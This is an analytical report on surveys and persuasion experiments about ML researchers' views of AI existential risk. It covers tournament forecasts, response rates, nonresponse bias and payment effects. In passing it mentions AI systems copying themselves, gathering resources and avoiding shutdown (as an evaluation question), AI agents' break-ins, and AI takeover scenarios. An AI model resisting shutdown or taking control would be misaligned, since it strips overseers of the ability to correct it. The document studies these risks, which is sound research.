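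The ten experts disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Their estimates ranged from 0.001% to 80% for high-impact failures, and from zero to 15% for the whole sequence. The expert who gave 15% had assigned the six premises probabilities that multiply to only 0.4%. This person may also have been counting routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, or may have found each premise less likely when considering it alone. With only ten people and such varied answers, replacing one or two could change the median a great deal.

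A dozen earlier reviewers, several of them philosophers or AI safety researchers, had also answered Carlsmith's questions. Their estimates of the risk ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The highest came from Soares, the speaker at Harvard. Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the dramatic scenario that Field gave to experts, put the risk at 0.5% because he thought people could probably correct misbehaving AI systems with help from other AI systems.

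The reviewer who seems most similar to the pilot's readers was a software engineer on an AI research team. The engineer gave 80% to alignment being difficult and 10% to high-impact failures, because they expected early accidents to warn developers in time. The superforecasters' figures fall in the same place, and the interviewees who trusted testing held a similar view. An academic computer scientist put the overall risk below 0.001%, but seems to have misread one of the premises.

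Carlsmith also reported moving only somewhat toward the superforecasters' views after reading their reviews. Carlsmith gave three reasons for not moving further: the written arguments were not very persuasive, it was unclear how far to trust superforecasters on questions that reach decades ahead, and Carlsmith had already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower. A superforecaster could give similar reasons for not moving toward Carlsmith's view.

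### Four months of argument in a tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a larger test of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers). They forecast alone and then in teams, and the institute offered prizes for good written reasoning. For questions about 2100, which nobody can score yet, it rewarded people who correctly predicted the other participants' forecasts.

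Only some of the experts worked on AI, and only some of those were ML researchers. The group included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, but also graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

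They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when a wrong forecast can't embarrass them for decades. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

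A more innocent explanation is that the participants had little to teach one another. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, saw little evidence that either group knew much about the subject that McCluskey didn't already know. If both sides had already heard the arguments, hearing them again would give even open-minded people no reason to change their forecasts.

Some participants also dispute how much arguing there was. One objected that "barely any arguing happened" in their own group and that most superforecasters had not engaged with the case for AI risk in any depth. Another estimated that only about a third of their group took part in the discussion, and recalled a member who thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. McCluskey thought the efforts at persuasion were spread too thinly over 59 questions and mostly stopped being useful after a couple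 of weeks. These complaints come from a few people in different teams, and other teams may have done better, but they make the tournament weak evidence about how much thorough discussion can change minds.

McCluskey had one clear success, with a teammate who thought it a great mystery how an AI system could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the teammate began to think the problem might be solvable. This worked because the reading answered the teammate's particular doubt. In the pilot, Field's experiment and the tournament, nobody found out what people doubted before giving them material.

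One such doubt was whether advanced AI would arrive soon enough to matter, and a survey after the tournament gives some idea of how important that doubt was. The superforecasters who answered had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and they raised it to 1% when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. (The two questions defined extinction slightly differently.) So a text that completely persuaded superforecasters to expect advanced AI by 2070 might quadruple their estimate and still leave it at a sixth of the experts' estimate under the same assumption.

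### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute responded to the complaint about thin discussion with a smaller and much more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Few of the 22, if any, seem to have been ML researchers of the kind Gates and Burns surveyed.

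The institute asked the sceptics to prepare by reading the essay series *The Most Important Century*, by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and related material on AI risk. It paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

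| Probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, with nearly all the movement on the concerned side. But percentage points can hide changes in small probabilities, since a sceptic who doubled an estimate of 0.1% would move by only a tenth of a point. Comparing odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) treats the two sides more equally. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end, so the two groups still disagreed enormously despite some convergence.

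Even this overstates the discussion's effect. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without destroying humanity, and one gave no reason. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the news alone would have changed their estimates. The sceptics, whom the reading list was meant to inform, showed no clear direction of change after eighty hours of work. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them (another corrected a typing error), and the group's mean fell while its median rose.

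The sceptics were unusually hard to persuade, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose them from tournament participants who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and defended that view well. This excluded anyone the tournament's arguments had persuaded. The result is therefore good evidence that more of the same arguments don't persuade confident, well-informed sceptics, but poor evidence about a typical ML researcher, who in early 2022 had probably never heard of AI alignment.

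### Understanding without agreement

The two sides seem to have understood each other's arguments and still disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the other was mostly accurate. Both groups knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and that the case for expecting it rests more on theory than on evidence. Both also knew that the concerned group thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem and that competition would make developers careless. This counts against the idea that sceptics would become worried if they understood the argument, although Field's version of that idea was about experts who didn't know the literature, and these sceptics did.

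A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's own account of the project pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the first claim on the concerned group's list, that survival would require many things to go right. The omission may matter because the sceptics' leading argument is the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. People tend to start by assuming one outcome and count the steps needed to reach the other, which seems less likely the more steps it needs. However, the report quotes only one participant for the concerned group's claim, so it may not have been central to the group's thinking.

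The groups agreed more on other questions than on their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Like the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, the sceptics expected powerful AI but doubted that it would soon defeat humanity.

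The participants and organisers considered about 250 questions whose answers might change participants' minds. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%.

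That is a small effect for one of the best questions available, but it partly follows from the arithmetic. Suppose that someone puts the risk at 0.1% and would raise it to 1% after seeing a certain piece of evidence. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is, so

0.1% ≥ (chance of seeing the evidence) × 1%,

which means that the chance of seeing it can't be more than 10%. The same is true of a reading. A consistent sceptic at 0.1% can't expect an essay to raise their estimate to 1%, because if they did, their estimate should be higher already. Sceptics can still be surprised, but they will always think it unlikely beforehand.

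The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but expected to respond to demonstrations in real systems. The pilot's readers also asked for such demonstrations. The break-ins by AI agents that METR examined in August 2026 are closer to one than anything the sceptics had seen in 2023. Asking the same 11 people for new forecasts would now probably reveal more than giving them another essay.

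Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried by 2030. People may follow their peers out of loyalty, or they may reason that if colleagues they trust have changed their minds, something important must have happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. A researcher reading alone doesn't see their peers change their minds, which is one of the things that would most change their own. This may be another reason the pilot's readers wanted to hear what AI researchers thought.

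### Who turned out to be right so far

Whether it is bad that so few people changed their minds depends on who was right to begin with. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Four of those 38 questions were about AI systems' test scores.

| Result that AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
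|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more and would have done better on these questions to listen to the experts. However, the four results all reflect the same burst of progress, so they are not independent tests, and superforecasters were closer on other technologies. Domain experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in whatever technology they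 are asked about, which would have helped their forecasts on AI and hurt them on carbon capture.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Participants with better short-term records were as worried about the long term as the others. The results so far therefore give neither side a good reason to defer to the other about extinction.

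More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

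## Who agrees to take part, and how does that bias the results?

Most ML researchers ignore invitations to studies like these. Recent response rates range from about 2% to 15%, and Gates and Burns didn't publish one for the pilot. A low response rate doesn't bias the results by itself, but they will be biased if the people who reply think differently from those who don't (nonresponse bias). AI Impacts has looked for this bias in its short surveys and found little sign that it matters much. Nobody seems to have looked for it among researchers who spent an hour talking or an afternoon reading.

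### How many people reply

The 2023 AI Impacts survey has the best-documented response rate. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from six AI publication venues and found 18,459 working email addresses. They received 2,778 replies, which is 15% of the people they could reach, or 13% of the names. Field estimates a response rate of about 10% from 1,090 emails but calls it uncertain, since some participants may have found the survey another way. Gates, recalling from memory, thought that usually under 5% of the conference authors invited to the 2022 interviews had replied. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 ML professionals a week to offer them a call, and 2.3% responded.

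| Study | What it asked people to do | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Answer questions for about 15 minutes | 15% |
| Field | Answer questions and read a passage, about 15 minutes | About 10% |
| Gates, 2022 interviews | Talk for up to an hour | Usually under 5%, from memory |
| Arkose, 2023–2025 | Book a call, 37 minutes on average | 2.3% |
| Gates and Burns, 2022 pilot | Read and answer questions for five hours | Not published |

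Larger requests seem to get fewer replies, but the studies also differed in pay, year and how persistently they followed up. Following up can make a big difference by itself. In 2022, AI Impacts got replies from 8% to 9% of people when it tested different invitations, compared with about 17% after several reminders.

Gates said only that the pilot "wasn't sent out to that many people". For the interviews, Gates remembered a response rate of 5% at the upper end. At that rate, Gates and Burns would have needed about 560 invitations to get 28 readers. The pilot's response rate could easily have been lower because the survey took five hours, or the pay could have raised it.

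A 15% response rate is respectable for a large survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that suggests a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. It also cites a recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 50% larger than its own and had a 4% response rate.

### Why researchers reply or refuse

Gates thought the low participation rate had biased the interviews towards friendly, sociable people who had time and who wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the money. Gates didn't list an interest in AI safety, probably because the invitation didn't mention the subject. It described a study of productive AI researchers' views on AI and the future of the field, and gave two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and one about the attitudes recipients would want their colleagues to have.

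Leaving AI safety out of the invitation makes it harder for people to accept or refuse because of their views on it, which probably reduced bias. But the wording was not perfectly neutral, because a researcher who wants to change colleagues' minds, in any direction, has an extra reason to answer an email that asks about doing so. Gates did not compare different versions of the email, so the size of these effects is unknown.

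If researchers do recognise the subject, their opinions about it can affect whether they take part. People already worried about AI may reply because they want their view counted. AI Impacts thinks this probably happens with its own surveys, and a handful of people have written in to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. People who think the worry is nonsense may also reply, to object. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports AI Impacts' 2016 survey, notes that researchers with strong views may be more likely to respond. If both camps reply more than everyone else, their effects on the average may roughly cancel, but the field will look more divided than it is.

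People who object to a survey sometimes refuse to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent decades criticising AI research, wouldn't answer an older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) recounts that he called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 people at random from those who hadn't replied and pressed them by personal email, but only three responded. Two of them expected advanced AI earlier than the median for their group and one expected it later, so they didn't look like a group of sceptics missing from the results. But the other 25 still didn't respond, and people who agree to a polite request may have little in common with Dreyfus.

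In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take its survey a link where they could explain why. Out of tens of thousands of people, twelve did. Two of them declined because they expected such research to lead to support for slowing AI down and to attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Their absence would make the remaining researchers look slightly more worried than the whole field, but twelve answers are too few to estimate how many others felt the same way.

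*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The effect on stated concern is unclear, because someone who expects AI to become extremely capable may find the prospect exciting, frightening or both.

### How AI Impacts tested for bias

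The 2023 survey includes the most detailed check of who replied. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who replied and 589 who did not, and calculated how likely various groups were to reply compared with the average. Applying their figures to the overall response rate of 15% gives a rough rate for each group.

| Group | Likelihood of replying, compared with average | Rough response rate | How the group's answers differed |
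|---|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% | 9% | Same median risk of extinction or similar (5%) as academics |
| Women | 66% | 10% | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10% | No significant difference in when they expected advanced AI |
| People in Asia | 84% | 13% | Those who studied there as undergraduates gave a higher median risk (10%) |

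Missing people distort an average only if they would have answered differently. The error is

(share who didn't reply) × (average among those who replied − average among those who didn't).

At a 15% response rate, a survey is off by 8.5 percentage points if respondents and nonrespondents differ by 10 points, but nonresponse causes no error if they don't differ. The largest shortfall in the table, among people in industry, seems to have had little effect on the headline risk figure. Women made up only about a tenth of both samples, which limits the error from their underrepresentation. The shortage of people in Asia probably made researchers look slightly less worried than they are.

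Earlier surveys found much the same. In 2016, AI Impacts compared 406 people who replied with 399 who didn't, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 20% response rate and no worrying signs of bias in a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. However, *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), which draws on the same round of surveys, found that people who replied were more likely to be academics and had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it).

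Both the 2019 and 2023 surveys were short of established researchers and people in industry. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found, in AI Impacts' 2022 data, that researchers with five years' experience or less rated the risks higher than more experienced researchers did. A sample short of senior people could therefore overstate concern. It's hard to correct for this with confidence, though, because such patterns aren't stable. In the 2022 data, people who had studied in North America were more likely than those who had studied in Asia to see a serious chance of a very bad outcome, but in 2023 those who had studied in Asia gave the higher median estimate of extinction risk. The two comparisons used different questions, which may explain some of the reversal.

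Demographic checks also can't show whether people replied because of their opinions, so AI Impacts relies on less direct evidence. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and this group should include nearly everyone who works on existential risk. Even if everyone in the group gave risk estimates at the very top of the range, removing them would only shift the median to the answer previously at about the 45th percentile, which AI Impacts says is also 5%. The median among people who had thought little about the subject supports the same conclusion.

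This is a good argument that safety enthusiasts are not producing the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence that non-respondents would have agreed with it, since a researcher can know nothing about AI risk and still answer because they find the future of AI exciting. In 2022, AI Impacts also tried invitations with different logos, including that of Soares's organisation, and saw no systematic difference in response. This wasn't a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation changed at the same time. AI Impacts still lists nonresponse bias among the survey's weaknesses.

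We can learn little about the pilot from these checks. A researcher who will answer questions for 15 minutes may not be willing to read eight texts about alignment, and 28 people are too few for a useful comparison with those who declined.

### What a 10% response rate leaves open

Field's most quotable result is that 77% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If 10% of the people invited replied, how many of all the people invited would agree? The lowest possible answer assumes that everyone who stayed silent disagrees:

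0.10 × 0.77 = 0.077.

The highest assumes that all of them agree:

(0.10 × 0.77) + 0.90 = 0.977.

Without further assumptions, the share could therefore be anywhere from about 8% to 98%. Dominitz and Manski (2024) give the general formula in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. If a share r of people reply and a share a of those agree, the share who agree among everyone lies between r × a and r × a + (1 − r).

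The width of this range is 1 − r, here 90 percentage points, however many people receive the survey. If Field had written to ten times as many researchers and 10% had again replied, the usual margin of error would have shrunk from about 8 points either way with 111 people to about 2.5 with 1,110, but the range would have been just as wide. The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a 2024 *New York Times*/Siena College poll. The pollsters reached 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4%, and published a margin of error of 2.8 points. By the formula, Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote could have been anywhere from under 1% to over 99%.

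The ends of Field's range are implausible. Agreement would be as low as 8% only if every one of the roughly 980 researchers who didn't reply disagreed. A more realistic approach is to ask how many times likelier to reply people who agree would have to be to change the result substantially. Dividing the odds of agreement in the sample, 0.77 / 0.23 = 3.35, by that number gives the odds among everyone invited.

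| How likely people who agree are to reply, compared with people who don't | Share of everyone invited who agree |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 87% |
| Equally likely | 77% |
| Twice as likely | 63% |
| Three times as likely | 53% |
| Five times as likely | 40% |

For agreement to be a minority view among the researchers Field contacted, those who agree would have to be more than 3.3 times as likely to reply as those who don't. That would be a much larger effect than any in AI Impacts' comparison, but people's opinions about a survey's subject may affect whether they reply more than their job or gender does, especially if they can see what the subject is. Field's consent form said the survey would assess familiarity with "AI safety concepts", and Field deliberately included fellows from a safety programme. Most of the researchers Field contacted would probably agree with the statement, but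 77% may well be too high.

### What random assignment protects

Field's reading experiment is less vulnerable to this problem than the 77% figure. Participants were randomly assigned a passage only after agreeing to take part, so researchers who ignored the email were missing from all four groups. If the volunteers were unusually curious about AI risk, the readers of Russell's excerpt should have been about as curious as the readers of the WIRED article. The difference between the groups is therefore still a fair estimate of the passage's effect on people like the volunteers.

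The average effect among volunteers may be a poor estimate of the effect on people who declined. Suppose a passage raises concern by 0.5 points among open-minded researchers and has no effect on others. If 60% of the volunteers are open-minded, the average effect in the experiment is 0.3 points. If only 20% of everyone invited is open-minded, the average effect on all of them would be 0.1 points. The experiment would have measured the effect on its volunteers correctly, but an organiser who expected the same effect on the whole field would overestimate it.

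The pilot did not assign texts at random, but largely the same people rated every text, which limits how much differences between raters could affect the ranking. The ranking could still be different among researchers who declined, for example if people who won't give five hours to a survey also have less patience with long texts.

Volunteers may still be the right people to study if the goal is to choose an essay to email to researchers, because researchers who delete a survey invitation will probably delete the essay too. But this holds only if the same people would open both, and some of the pilot's readers presumably took part for the money.

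### Losing people along the way

Random assignment is less effective at preventing bias if people leave after being assigned to groups. In Field's study, 24 of the 111 participants (22%) did not get past the reading to the last third of the survey. If they left because they were short of time, the loss mainly makes the results less precise, but if one of the passages annoyed them, it can produce a difference between the groups even when the reading changed no one's answers.

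Suppose that 28 people start each passage, that no passage changes anyone's mind, and that average agreement with "catastrophic risks are overstated" is 3.1 out of 5. Six sceptics who average 4.5 give up in disgust at Aschenbrenner's scenario, while the six who leave the WIRED group are typical. Average agreement among the 22 remaining readers of the scenario is then

(28 × 3.1 − 6 × 4.5) / 22 = 2.7.

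The scenario's readers now look 0.4 points more concerned than the control group, although the text persuaded nobody. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading avoids this error, because the people who stayed didn't change their answers. It doesn't help if the people who left would have reacted differently, for instance by becoming more sceptical.

Field doesn't say how many people left each group. Field also doesn't seem to know the occupations of most of the people who left, since the published shares of academics, engineers and safety researchers fit a total of 86 people, not 111. Field tries to reduce selection bias by reporting the three professions separately, but the missing occupations limit how well this works. Even with complete data, it couldn't correct for the ways academics who chose to reply may differ from those who didn't.

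The Harvard event lost a larger share of its audience. About 180 people attended, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, but Kestin and Soares could match only 89 people across the two. Among those 89, 23 more people became more concerned than became less concerned. The 40 people who answered only beforehand would cancel that difference only if at least 23 more of them became less concerned than became more concerned. Only 7% of the matched group became less concerned, so attrition is unlikely to have reversed the result, though it could have exaggerated it.

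A bigger distortion at Harvard came from who chose to attend. Before the event, 93% of the matched group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey with the same wording, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Age and the passage of time may explain some of the gap, since only four of the 89 were undergraduates and AI had advanced considerably. But people who spend a weekday evening at a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title are not a representative sample of the university.

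Interviewers can also introduce bias during a study by choosing whom to ask a question. Of the 55 interviewees with a recorded answer, 24% were potentially interested in alignment work, but Gates had tended to skip the people least likely to say yes. If none of the other 42 was interested, the share of all 97 interviewees falls to 13%, which is probably closer to the truth.

Gates also chose five of the 97 interviewees because they seemed particularly useful to talk to about safety. Their interviews made up nearly half of the 11 in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which Gates posted in May 2022. A commenter reasonably but wrongly concluded from the transcripts that many AI researchers were well aware of the arguments about AI risk. Gates replied that most of the conference authors they had interviewed hadn't heard of AI alignment, and that the five had thought about it "uncommonly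 much".

Arkose's results passed through more filters than any of the others. It spoke to 311 professionals, but only 52% gave feedback immediately after the call. Of those, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. As with Field's 77%, the share among everyone called depends on how the people who didn't respond would have answered, and could be anywhere from 41% to 89%.

Arkose also emailed only the conference authors it judged most likely to benefit. If every reply led to a call and the other percentages held for these authors, 1,000 emails would produce 23 calls, 12 people giving feedback and 9 saying that the call had sped them up. Nine may be a good result for 1,000 emails, but it isn't evidence that 78% of ML researchers would respond well to a call.

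### The field itself has changed

Even a random sample of conference authors would now differ from the one Gates and Burns drew in 2022. A language model used the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026 (except NeurIPS 2026, which was still to come) to classify them, and it labeled 2,328 as AI safety research.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
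|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, two conferences | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

The pilot's readers came from the 2021 conferences. Treating the share of papers as the share of authors, which is only roughly right, the chance that 28 randomly chosen authors would include at least one with a safety paper was

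1 − (1 − 0.0066)²⁸ ≈ 17%

in 2021. With the 2026 share of 8.3%, it is about 91%. A repeat of the pilot would therefore probably include two or three people who had published on safety, and many more who had heard colleagues talk about it.

Researchers who publish safety papers don't necessarily fear extinction. The largest category is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, with 657 papers, while only 34 are about scheming and deception. Much of the growth in safety papers has come from outside the community that worries most about existential risk. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on a prepared list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text was available.

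Familiarity with AI alignment also seems to have grown. In early 2022, 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of it. In Field's later sample, 70% of the academics said they knew at least a little about the alignment problem, which is a stricter test. The samples differ too much to measure the change precisely, and Field's consent form may have attracted people who already knew the subject.

A different mix of readers could change the pilot's ranking even if nobody's taste had changed. Russell's essay may seem less informative to someone who has met its argument several times, and Carlsmith's talk may seem less strange. Anyone repeating the pilot should ask participants before the reading starts what they already know, as Field did, and compare the newcomers, separately from everyone else, with the 2022 readers.

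## What does paying readers do to the results?

Payment probably makes these samples more representative, because it attracts researchers who would never read about AI risk without being paid. It may also lead some people to skim the texts and others to give more favorable answers than they believe. Experiments suggest that people who guess what an experimenter wants usually change their answers only a little. Gates and Burns have no record of how long anyone in the pilot spent on a text, so the amount of skimming is unknown.

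### What researchers received

| Study | Time asked for | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and Burns, 2022 pilot | 5 hours | No sum published |
| Gates, 2022 interviews | Up to an hour | No sum published |
| AI Impacts, 2016 survey | 12 minutes | "A financial reward", no sum given |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | About 15 minutes | $50, or the same amount to charity |

The $50 works out to about $200 an hour. At that rate, the pilot's 28 readers would have received $1,000 each, or $28,000 in total. Gates and Burns may have paid much less per hour, so this only illustrates how expensive long readings can become.

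The Long-Term Future Fund granted Gates $9,900 in February 2022 for a study of AI researchers' perceptions of safety, according to *April 2023*, a report on the fund's spending (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Gates was interviewing researchers that month and the next, so the grant was probably for the same project. If the whole grant had gone to the 97 interviewees, each would have received an average of about $102. The true average could be lower if some of the grant paid for other costs, such as transcription, or higher if Gates had other money for the interviewees.

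Gates offered more money for the 11 interviews in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* than for those in the main academic study of 86 researchers, which was separate. The 11 included the five people Gates had picked individually, who were generally more senior and worked at particular organisations. These were the people Gates did not expect to have reached without paying.

### Who replies

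AI Impacts tested the effect of payment directly. Before the main 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues selected two groups of about 1,000 people, each 5% of the email addresses they had collected. They offered one group $50 or a donation and the other nothing. The paid group had a substantially higher response rate, so four days after the first invitations the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

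That was a sensible way to run a survey, but it ended the experiment early. Testing whether payment changes a survey's results, as well as the number of respondents, would require comparing the answers of the paid and unpaid groups. Only the people who replied in the first few days did so without an offer of money. Even if the unpaid group had replied at the survey's overall rate of 15%, it would have included only 150 respondents, and most questions went to only some of them.

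Research on other surveys gives a rough idea of how payment affects response rates. *Incentives in Web Studies* (Göritz, 2006) combined 32 experiments and found that material incentives raised the odds of responding to an online survey by 19%. If 10% of people would reply without an incentive, about 11.7% would reply with one. Many of those incentives were small or were entries in a prize draw, so $50 could well have a larger effect. *The Use and Effects of Incentives in Surveys* (Singer and Ye, 2013) reviews the wider literature and concludes that cash works better than gifts, and that money sent with the invitation works better than money promised for completing the survey. The pilot and the AI Impacts surveys all promised payment on completion.

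A higher response rate helps most if the extra people differ from those who would have replied anyway. Groves, Singer and Corning (2000) proposed in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* that people weigh different reasons for taking part, so money should matter most to those with little other reason to say yes. They found that a $5 payment raised participation more among people who were less involved in their communities. Later tests by Groves, Couper and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias*, gave mixed results on whether incentives especially attract people less interested in the topic.

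Payment can make a sample more typical even without this special attraction. Suppose 10% of researchers are already interested in AI risk, and without payment 30% of them reply, compared with 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 researchers, 30 interested and 45 uninterested people reply, so the interested make up 40% of the sample. If payment raises both response rates by ten percentage points, 40 interested and 135 uninterested people reply, and the interested share falls to 23%. That is still more than twice their true share of 10%.

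Payment may also bias the sample, since $50 presumably means more to a PhD student than to a senior engineer at a technology company. That would fit the low response rate among people in industry, though they may also have been busier or less free to discuss their work. A sample with too many junior people could overstate concern about AI. Offering a donation to charity may help a little in recruiting people who don't need the money. Grace and colleagues also used donations in some countries because they could offer nothing else there.

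AI Impacts has suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 to estimate how much bias remains. Imagine that a survey offers $50 to one random group and $200 to another. In the $50 group, 15% reply and 60% of them agree with some statement. In the $200 group, 30% reply and 55% agree. If everyone who would reply for $50 would also reply for $200, the share agreeing among the people who need the larger payment is

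(0.30 × 55% − 0.15 × 60%) / 0.15 = 50%.

Reluctant researchers are then ten points less likely to agree than willing ones. The other 70% still haven't replied and may be different again, but a trend across two or three payment levels would be better evidence about them than their job titles are. The study would be expensive, since paying $50 to each of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 would have cost up to $139,000 before any larger offers.

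### How carefully they read

The pilot scheduled three and a half hours of material for each of 28 people, or 98 hours in total, but they may have spent much less time on it.

The schedule gave participants 30 minutes for the first 37 minutes of Carlsmith's talk, so they had to play the recording at about 1.2 times normal speed or read the transcript. When a commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* asked how many people had watched all of the assigned section of Gates's talk, Gates had no viewing data. Gates assumed that most people had sped the video up, and guessed that they had watched it at least as thoroughly as everything else because they seemed to like it. That guess is reasonable, but people can like a talk without watching all of it.

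Paying people gets them to open a text more reliably than it gets them to concentrate on it. With a flat fee, someone who finishes a five-hour survey in two and a half hours doubles their hourly pay. Paying by the hour removes that incentive but rewards people for working slowly or overstating their hours. There is some evidence that readers in the pilot made a real effort. Their written comments fill about 60 pages, or roughly two pages per reader, and someone there only for the money could have written far less. But the comments don't show whether people had finished a text before criticising it.

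Skimming matters less for the pilot's ranking than for an experiment on whether reading changes minds. If people who don't read a text are unaffected by it, then

measured effect = (share who read it) × (effect on those who read it).

A passage that raises concern by 0.5 points among its readers will appear to raise it by 0.3 if only 60% of the group reads it. Detecting the smaller effect takes 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many participants, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the share who read.

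Comprehension questions can estimate that share. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and people who didn't read the passage guess at random. If 70% answer correctly and a share k knows the answer, then

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.70,

which gives k = 0.60. The questions have to be about details that a reader could only get from that particular text. Many ML researchers could answer a general question about badly chosen objectives without opening Russell's essay, though fewer could say which example Russell used. Asking the control group the same questions would show how many people knew the answers already.

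Dropping everyone who fails the questions can bias the comparison in the same way as attrition. It is safer to compare the full groups and then divide the measured effect by the share who read. In the example, 0.3 / 0.6 gives the true effect of 0.5 points. This result applies only to people who read when assigned a text, because the others might have reacted differently.

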